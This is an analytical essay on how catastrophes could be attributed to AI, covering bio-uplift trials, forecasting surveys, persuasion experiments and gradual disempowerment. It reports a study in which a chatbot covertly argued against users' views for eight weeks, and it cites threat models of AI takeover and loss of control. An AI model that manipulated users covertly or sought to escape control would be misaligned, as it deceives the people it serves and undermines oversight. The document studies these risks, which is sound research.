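In 2025, according to Righetti, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that without safeguards its Mythos 5 model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

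These statements are compatible with the result of the 2025 trial. They concern newer models, and a developer may sensibly prepare for a danger before anyone has demonstrated it in a laboratory. They also concern what a model could do without safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes releasing one underlying model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The uplift available to a terrorist depends on how well Fable's safeguards and the checks on Mythos applicants work.

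The evidence is thinner for experts than for novices. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which teams spent 16 hours on one of two research scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. These are participants' opinions, not results from a control group. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was.

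Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold, but asked what score would have reached it. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the human tests behind the company's judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts.

### The 2025 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming AI had reached certain capabilities. The table gives the median expert's answers and the attributable fractions they imply.

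| Supposition | Annual risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 80% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 25% |

The safeguards include protecting AI models against attempts to bypass their restrictions and legally requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is a fall from 1.25% in a different scenario, although people sometimes quote 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% as one sequence. This hardly changes the conclusion that a large human-caused epidemic in the 1.5% world would probably not have happened without the AI capability, while an identical epidemic in the world with safeguards probably would have happened anyway.

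These fractions use 0.3% as the risk in the comparison world, which isn't quite right for either. That figure is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI reaches the capability. If a forecaster gives the median figures and puts that chance at 10%, the risk without the capability must be about 0.17% for the forecasts to be consistent. This is because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is roughly 0.3%. The attributable fraction in the 1.5% world then rises from 80% to 89%.

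The 25% figure is less reliable because screening orders for genetic material would also stop some attackers who have no AI. The right comparison is therefore a world with the same safeguards but without the AI capability. If the safeguards alone would have lowered the baseline to 0.2%, AI would account for half of the remaining 0.4%. The survey did not include an estimate of the baseline with safeguards, which a court or government would need to say whether an epidemic in the safeguarded world was due to AI.

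The experts also misjudged how soon the first condition would be met. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

### How forecasters reacted to the trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, in which 77 forecasters predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, with medians of 30% and 40%.

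The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, although AI had by then met the condition that earlier forecasters had expected to raise it to 1.5%. Because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but they suggest that the earlier forecasters gave a single test score more weight than the later ones did once a model had achieved it.

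Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a more worrying trial would imply. If 25% of an AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of an internet group, AI would account for 80% of the successes in the AI group. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, which puts AI's share of outbreaks at about 57%. We should expect this share to be somewhat lower than the share of trial successes, because the survey's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and trained biologists who attack may not need the help that novices do.

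### When ordinary tools include AI

All these comparisons require people working without AI, who are becoming hard to find because an ordinary internet search now gives people AI help without their asking for it. To create their control group, Hong and colleagues had to use firewalls on both the network and the participants' devices to block chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI.

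Imagine a trial in 2030 in which 40% of people succeed with a new model. The uplift depends on the control group:

| Control group | Success | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2030 with all AI blocked | 5% | 8 | 88% |
| People in 2021 with the internet | 10% | 4 | 75% |
| People in 2030 with the AI everyone already has | 30% | 1.3 | 25% |

The last row shows only what the new model adds, so it understates AI's total contribution. The first row may overstate it, because people who have always relied on AI may be worse at finding things out without it than people were in 2021. Blocking their access would then measure their dependence on AI as well as the help it gives them.

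A record of how people performed before AI was common avoids both problems, as long as later trials use the same tasks and recruit similar people. The 2025 trial supplies part of such a record. But cheaper equipment and better instructional videos could raise success rates between 2021 and 2030 even without AI, so comparing those years would overstate AI's effect.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. One of the organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released during the trial. The organiser recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers use for each release still predict anything. They put the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million and consider the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

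### Are laboratory skill and intent the real limits?

Sceptics argue that most would-be attackers were never held back by a lack of information. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Part of that skill, called tacit knowledge, is hard to write down. The paper's trial seems to support the sceptics, since novices with excellent AI models did no better overall than those without them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

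In their reply for SecureBio, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think that some dangerous work doesn't require it.

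A second reply, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), re-examined the trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed the first step of one task, which was planning that needed only a computer. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was up to 41%, rather than 21%.

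The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that the 2025 result understates what current models can do. But better advice doesn't remove the skill barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, even though someone else had equipped and stocked the laboratory. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case correct advice would help the others less.

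The argument from intent is that very few people want to cause a pandemic, and biological attacks have been rare. Righetti assumes that, among people with a science or engineering degree, only about 0.03 per million would try in a given year. He raises that figure to 0.06 per million when AI makes the work easier. Nobody has measured either number, and an error in them would change the estimated risk in direct proportion.

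Rare intent would not necessarily change AI's share of the risk. If one-tenth as many people try, with or without AI, both p₁ and p₀ fall to a tenth of their value and the attributable fraction stays the same. Rare intent is a reason to think AI-assisted pandemics are unlikely, and a government should consider it when setting its budget, but it is no reason to deny that AI was necessary for a pandemic that happened. The argument from skill is relevant to whether AI was necessary, because if AI can't help people past the hardest step, p₁ is hardly higher than p₀. The best evidence on this comes from models that are now more than a year old.

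### One pandemic under three headings

In the pandemic case, a group of terrorists uses an AI model to help start a pandemic with an engineered pathogen. A biosecurity agency would count this as a biological catastrophe, an AI developer as misuse and a counter-terrorism unit as an attack. All three would be right, because the first classifies the event by what killed people, the second by the tool the attackers used and the third by who the attackers were. The group's deliberate choice may matter to a court deciding whether the developer is liable, but the event still belongs in all three categories.

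Suppose people cause ten pandemics across many possible futures. Terrorists who needed AI cause four, terrorists who didn't need it cause two, a state that needed it causes one, and laboratory accidents that didn't involve AI cause three. The biological total is ten, the AI total is five and the terrorism total is six. Adding these totals gives 21 because some pandemics are counted more than once.

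Adding categories is safe when they are all based on the same distinction, such as who caused the event. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters considered AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats as separate subjects. For bioweapons, the paper adds the forecasts for use by states to those for use by anyone else, which is reasonable because an attacker is normally one or the other. Adding a forecast for AI misuse would count attacks by states and terrorists using AI twice. In the example, sorting the pandemics by who caused them gives six for terrorists, one for states and three for accidents, which add up to ten.

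## When AI weakens the institutions that would have coped

Investigators could look for the AI system's recommendation in the war case and for a record of the group's questions in the pandemic case. They would find no such definite evidence in the institutions case, where the damage builds up over fifteen years. Historians could not say who was responsible or on what day governments lost the ability to prevent a famine. The only event with a clear date is a volcanic eruption, which AI did not cause.

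Researchers have described several ways AI could still be a cause of such a catastrophe. They differ on what AI would contribute and on whether such a catastrophe needs a shock at all.

### Four accounts of a slow catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI as an amplifier of dangers researchers already knew about. Their diagram begins with AI's effects on power and on information. AI can intensify rivalry between states, help technology companies grow rich enough to resist regulation, and let governments watch their citizens more closely. Recommendation algorithms spread content that makes people angry, because anger holds their attention. Synthetic media make false stories convincing and let a guilty politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

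These effects contribute to known dangers in different ways. Surveillance could help to establish a permanent repressive regime. Misinformation makes people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic, and polarised parliaments find it harder to pass laws against any danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have little effect on natural dangers such as volcanoes, except through this general damage to politics, which is the effect this section is about.

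In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions, none of them existential alone, build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

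Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust obstructs efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Someone who looked only at the trigger, the cyberattack, would still identify AI as a cause. In the institutions case, the trigger is an eruption, so looking only at the trigger would miss AI's role.

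The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales published a polycrisis model in May 2025 in which the interacting harms from AI are together enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He concentrates on harms that damage society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks may exhaust governments, much as COVID-19 at times left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people may be so well protected that they see no need to act, and disinformation may prevent everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong.

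Bales's causal claim is deliberately modest. He considers requiring that the catastrophe would not have happened without the interactions, but does not adopt that condition. His model could therefore still include a collapse that AI's harms would have caused without interacting. He also concentrates on extreme concentration of power, loss of control to AI systems and AI takeover as the final stages. He mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, which is the route closest to the case where AI weakens institutions.

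*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on human participation. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Businesses need workers, who spend their wages as customers. If AI does the work, governments and businesses have less reason to care what people want, and voting and consumer choice have much less influence.

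The paper's historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might develop in the same way. Companies could also use those profits to lobby against any attempt to reverse the change. Eventually people would be unable to influence what happens to them, even if every AI system did what its users asked and none sought power.

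Institutions in this scenario might not look weak. Kulveit and colleagues expect that public services could improve and crime could fall for a time. A government might get better at managing emergencies while losing its reasons to manage them for ordinary people's benefit.

| Account | AI's contribution | Separate shock needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Makes known dangers likelier or harder to handle | Usually |
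| Kasirzadeh | Causes many small disruptions that erode resilience | Yes, but it may be modest |
| Bales | Causes harms that make one another worse | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replaces the people on whom institutions depended | No |

Gradual disempowerment is also a case of overdetermination. A company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does, so no single company's decision changes the outcome, and no single company would count as a cause under the but-for test. AI as a whole would still count, because without it there would be nothing to replace people with. Competition would count too, if companies and states would have kept people in charge without it.

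### What a formula leaves out

In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki set out the probability of an existential outcome that comes with an AI-related catastrophe:

P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe).

If the chance of the catastrophe is 10%, and one in five such catastrophes comes with an existential outcome, the chance of both is 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki call the formula "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof". It is true of any two events, whether or not one causes the other.

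Suppose an AI-driven blackout kills millions of people in 2050, society recovers, and an unrelated asteroid wipes out humanity in 2090. If the forecast covers the whole century, this future counts towards the 2%. To blame the blackout for the extinction, someone would have to explain how it contributed, for example by ending a programme to deflect asteroids.

The formula also leaves out existential outcomes that don't involve the specified catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for these outcomes. A forecaster who omits that term assumes they have zero probability.

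Claims that AI contributed to a catastrophe by weakening institutions require a separate argument for every step from the initial failure to a permanent loss. Cyberattacks, misinformation and economic shocks all happen without advanced AI, so researchers have to show how AI changed their likelihood, scale or speed, or made them harder to control.

### Persuasion in experiments and outside them

The best evidence concerns the first step in the chain, where AI changes what people believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising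 real donations for Save the Children.

After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This matters for attribution because it suggests that much of AI's advantage over a skilled human campaigner comes from producing more information more quickly.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with ordinary campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, though some were much more persuasive than others.

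But people in such experiments have agreed to discuss the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income when the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a three-question index, the single conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion.

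The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.069. Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence that it grew over the eight weeks. This counts against a simple version of the accumulative hypothesis, in which each week of covert persuasion adds to the last. An important political effect is still possible, since a shift of even one percentage point could decide a close election if a chatbot company pushed most of its users in the same direction.

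*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also warns that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Successful covert campaigns might be hard to detect, but a claim that they exist still needs evidence.

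These experiments measured opinions and donations, not whether people believe a true warning about food supplies, which is what matters in the famine case. People might stop believing such warnings because they see so many fakes, even if no chatbot had changed their politics. Both the weak effects of covert persuasion and the strong effects found in laboratories are therefore only weak evidence about whether trust is in danger.

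### Forecasts of democratic decline

There is less evidence about whole governments, and it consists mostly of forecasts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of these, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid by 2030. Experts who expected more democratic backsliding argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

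Without any assumption about AI, the median expert forecast that the number would stay at about two. A forecaster who expects two might still see a 20% chance of four, so the experts may have thought further backsliding was possible without rapid progress. To calculate AI's excess risk, we would need the probability of the same decline with slower progress. If it were 10%, the excess risk would be 15 percentage points and the attributable fraction 60%. If it were 20%, the excess risk would be 5 points and the fraction 20%.

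Great-power rivalry could also confound the comparison, by speeding up AI research and giving leaders an excuse to suspend elections. A country can become authoritarian without collapsing, and the forecast doesn't cover whether the new government would cope worse with a famine.

### The weakened institution and the eruption

In the institutions case, both the eruption and the weakened governments are but-for causes of the famine. Which one people call "the" cause depends partly on what they want to explain. The eruption explains why the famine began when it did, while the weakened governments explain why two bad harvests killed more than a tenth of humanity. Since nobody can prevent an eruption, someone who wants to prevent the next famine would usually choose the governments.

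The size of the shock also matters. If a society collapses after an eruption so large that almost no government could have coped, the eruption deserves most of the attention. Kasirzadeh describes the opposite case, in which a system has become so fragile that even a modest disturbance can make it collapse. Modest disturbances are common, so if the cyberattack in her example had failed, a banking crisis might have started the same collapse a year later. In that case, preventing the cyberattack would achieve little, and the system's fragility would explain far more of the collapse than the attack would.

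Even if the institutions count as a cause, AI does not automatically count as one, because governments can also lose competence through budget cuts, corruption, inequality or political polarisation. Suppose a shock as large as the eruption happens once every 50 years on average. The table gives invented probabilities that governments would fail to cope with such a shock.

| What has weakened the institutions | Chance of failure in a shock | Annual risk of catastrophe |
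|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.04% |
| AI only | 4% | 0.08% |
| Economic and political trends only | 10% | 0.2% |
| Both | 20% | 0.4% |

AI alone adds only two percentage points to the chance of failure. Once the other trends have caused damage, it adds ten, because the harms make one another worse, as Bales describes. In the last row, removing AI would halve the annual risk, so AI's attributable fraction is 50%. The other trends' fraction is 80%, and the two fractions overlap. A historian could truthfully say both that AI would have done little damage to a healthy society and that half of such catastrophes would not have happened without it.

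### Separating AI from everything else

Nobody knows the real figures for such a table. The hardest to estimate is the risk from economic and political trends without AI, because those trends and AI would have come in the same years. Bales, for example, draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson about how inequality leads to instability, but inequality can cause instability without AI. AI contributes through this route only to the extent that it makes inequality worse than it would otherwise have been.

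Comparing countries that adopt AI with countries that don't could be misleading. A government that is already short of money and experienced staff may automate first because it has no alternative. Its later failures would then coincide with heavy use of AI, even if AI had slowed the decline. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by introducing AI to government offices in a random order and comparing the offices that have it with those that don't yet.

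Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly by tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. These measures could reveal a decline early, but a rise in AI use alongside a fall in voters' influence would not prove that one caused the other. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that makes people more capable from AI that takes away their influence.

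The result depends on the definition of AI too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which were already widely used when they wrote in 2022. For these, the comparison world might be a social network that shows posts in date order. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that can do most human work. Evidence that social media polarised voters would support the concern about its algorithms, but would be weak evidence for the concern about future systems.

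### Could AI be blamed for almost anything?

AI affects so many parts of life that a determined critic could trace almost any future disaster back to it. If a government failed in a flood, the critic could point to misinformation. If officials acted too slowly, the critic could say that they had lost their skills to automation, and if they acted too fast, that AI had rushed them. Because this kind of account fits every possible outcome, it explains little about why a particular disaster happened.

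Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that reinforces the risks but largely ignore feedback that would slow them down. People may strike, organise, elect different leaders or refuse to use the technology. A prediction that includes all the harms but none of these reactions will nearly always end in disaster.

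The criticism has merit, but the scenarios are not quite as one-sided as it suggests. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries. Bales admits that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, but sets such effects aside to examine how things could go badly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and reply that companies could use their growing wealth to influence the governments and cultures that might resist them. This gives us reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but an estimate should still account for it.

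Jedlička also thinks serious conflict might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If fear of AI led to a civil war, AI would be a but-for cause in the same thin sense as in a preventive attack on data centres.

The best reply to the general objection is that slow causes can be real even when no single step looks important. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gases, where each emission makes almost no difference but the total changes the climate. Scientists could test that claim without waiting for a catastrophe by studying separately how much gas people emit, how it traps heat and how the climate responds. Researchers could similarly divide the claim that AI weakens institutions into links and study each one.

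| Link | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake messages reduce belief in true ones | Show people more or fewer fakes at random, then a genuine warning | Both groups believe the warning equally |
| Distrust reduces compliance with rationing | Compare similar districts in past emergencies | Distrustful districts comply just as well |
| Automation erodes officials' skills | Automate some offices first, at random, then hold drills with the AI switched off | Both groups of offices perform equally well |
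| Bad decisions turn poor harvests into famine | Compare past food crises with similar harvest losses | Deaths follow the harvest, whoever governs |

A government could run the first and third tests now as experiments. The others rely on past emergencies, which are never quite alike, so their results would be less certain.

Even if every link passed its test, the total effect might be tiny. Suppose that fake messages reduce the share of people who trust official warnings by 5 percentage points, and that each point of lost trust reduces compliance with rationing by 0.2 points. Compliance then falls by one point, which would rarely turn a shortage into a famine. Researchers therefore have to measure how large each effect is as well as test whether it exists. They also have to look for thresholds, because one point might matter a lot if rationing breaks down once a certain number of people cheat.

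Testing each link separately also means that critics of AI can be shown to be wrong. If officials in automated offices did as well as the others in repeated drills, anyone who blamed the famine on lost skills would have to give up that part of the claim. The objection would be fair against someone who then just kept proposing other routes from AI to the famine.

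## How published forecasts decide what counts as AI-caused

People who work on AI often sum up their fears in one number, "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. The word "causes" is equally vague. Someone who expects AI-assisted pandemics but no AI takeover could give a high or low p(doom), depending on whether they count those pandemics as caused by AI.

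Forecasting questions have to be more exact, because someone may have to decide whether the answer was yes. Question-writers have chosen different rules about human decisions and about how far back to look for AI's contribution.

### What the questions require

Metaculus' Ragnarök question about AI's share of global catastrophes counts a catastrophe as due to an AI "failure-mode" if it results "principally from" the deployment of AI systems. In June 2026, the question had 468 forecasters and a combined estimate of 25%, down from 46% in May 2023. Forecasters may have come to see AI as safer or grown more worried about war and disease, or different people may have been answering.

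The word "principally" requires forecasters to rank causes. If removing either AI or nuclear weapons would have prevented a war, that alone does not make either one the principal cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different test. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely it is that the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a "proximate cause". The institute's definition covers any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" AI's substantial involvement in the year before. An event that meets this test counts even if a human decision came between AI's involvement and the harm, whereas a lawyer would expect "proximate cause" to exclude some harms that follow from another person's free and deliberate act.

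Metaculus also has a but-for question with a one-year window, which the institute posted both there and on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The Metaculus version, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. That figure is consistent with the 25% in the Ragnarök series because it is the probability that a much worse event happens at all, while the 25% is AI's share of global catastrophes, if one happens.

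Whoever creates a market on Manifold chooses its rules. In one series about disasters before 2029, a disaster counts only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and was not following an authorised person's orders. A market about a disaster costing $1 billion excludes cases where AI helps someone develop a weapon but takes no part in the decisions. Another market, about a disaster before 2030 that kills a million people or does $100 billion in damage, requires the harm to be "directly attributable to AI" but includes misuse and use in war.

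Around early 2025, traders put the chance of a disaster at 32% in the market that includes misuse. They gave a lower chance to a disaster killing 100,000 people under the rules that exclude cases where the AI was obeying instructions. Including misuse may not explain the whole gap, because the first market also counts financial damage and has a later deadline. Few people had traded on most of these questions, which left some prices inconsistent. Traders gave a 56% chance to a disaster killing at least 10,000 people but only 55% to one killing at least 1,000. Any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second, so the two prices cannot both be accurate.

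### The three cases under each rule

The table applies the causal part of each rule to the invented cases, ignoring deadlines and death tolls.

| Rule | War | Pandemic | Famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: results "principally" from AI | Arguable | Doubtful | No |
| Institute: but for AI in the past year | Yes, if the president would have waited | Probably | Probably not |
| Manifold: AI acts badly, without authorised orders | Probably | Depends who was authorised | Doubtful |
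| Manifold: "directly attributable", misuse included | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |

The institute's rule is the easiest to apply, because its 2022 tournament on existential risk included a thought experiment for nuclear weapons. Forecasters had to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the catastrophe would have been nearly as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause. The same experiment works for AI. If the system in the war case had crashed an hour before the launchers moved, human analysts would have assessed the movement, and the president might have waited.

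Without access to its model, the group in the pandemic case would have had a 10% chance of success instead of 40%. A 10% chance is not "extremely unlikely", so the case qualifies only if this particular pandemic would not have happened without AI. The probability of that is about 75%. The time limit is also hard to apply, because the disease takes two years to kill a tenth of humanity. If the "event" is the release, the model's help probably falls within the year before it, but if the event is the moment when deaths pass 10%, the help came too early.

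The test gives its oddest result for the famine, which it doesn't count as caused by AI even though AI is the reason the governments were weak. If every ministry's AI systems had stopped working a year before the eruption, the governments would have coped no better and perhaps worse, because the officials who could have done the work had already retired. A one-year window leaves out nearly everything in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The but-for definition that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used has no such window and could include all three cases, if they proved existential. But it is much harder to apply, because whoever judges the question has to decide how a whole society would have developed with different policies on AI.

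McCaslin and colleagues used other rules for some of their shorter-term questions. One question is whether an AI system will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2050, excluding only incidents that analysts can attribute entirely to human error or malice. In another, damage is "accidental" if the groups that designed or deployed the AI did not intend it. Read literally, this definition makes the pandemic an accident, because the developer designed and deployed the model and did not intend the deaths, while the terrorists only used it.

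### The same question put to different people

Four groups have answered the institute's question about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100. The definition hardly varied, but the answers did.

| Who answered | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% (median) |
| Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 3% (median) |
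| Experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed | 2022–2023 | 17% (mean) |

The highest answer is about 45 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with medians, since a few very high answers can pull up a mean. McCaslin and colleagues also found their experts through recommendations and did not expect the sample to be representative. Of their 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10%. Still, people can clearly agree on what "caused by AI" means and disagree about the risk.

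Past accuracy also doesn't settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, and none of those questions was about the end of the century.

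To see how wording affects forecasts, researchers have to put different versions of a question to similar people. Surveys of AI researchers come close to this. AI Impacts sends most of its questions to a randomly chosen 5–50% of respondents, according to its *FAQ*, so the people who see one version should resemble those who see another. In 2022 and 2023, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5%. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

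These medians are in the wrong order, because every catastrophe caused by a failure to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower question should get the lower answer. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a specific story to mind, much as listing particular diseases raised people's estimates in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. The difference in medians may exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. In 2023 the means were closer, at about 16% and 19%. Even so, a forecaster can't estimate how much of the risk comes from misuse by subtracting the second answer from the first, because the result would be negative.

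### The 2026 expert panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI-related catastrophe and about catastrophe from any cause. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related global catastrophe.

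| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

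The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk by dividing each respondent's forecast for AI by their forecast for any cause. The median share among experts was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The meaning of these shares depends on how panellists understood the AI question. The institute mostly calls the event "AI-related" in its summary, but once calls it "directly caused by AI". The war case is AI-related on almost any reading, but few people would say AI directly caused it, because a president gives the order. If the panel's question kept the institute's 2022 definition, a but-for contribution within a year would be enough, and "AI-related" would be the better description.

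The panel seems to have read "AI-driven" broadly when asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Some also mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Respondents evidently thought an event could be AI-driven even if a human attacker was involved, although they may have applied a stricter standard to the larger catastrophe.

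The Metaculus share of 25% looks low beside these figures. AI's overall share of catastrophes should be an average of its shares in futures with slower and faster progress, weighted by how many catastrophes occur in each. If those shares run from 30% to 67%, their average cannot be as low as 25%. Metaculus forecasters must therefore be less worried about AI relative to other dangers, or be excluding some cases that the panel included, which the word "principally" gives them reason to do.

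### Is a catastrophe without AI still imaginable?

The panellists may have disagreed about this partly because they were answering different questions. By 2060, AI may be as common in military headquarters and laboratories as electricity is now. Almost any war would then involve AI, whether or not AI was necessary for it.

Purely natural disasters are the clearest examples of catastrophes not caused by AI, but they account for little of the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 1% from a natural pathogen and 0.05% from other natural dangers. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether wars and engineered pandemics would have happened without AI.

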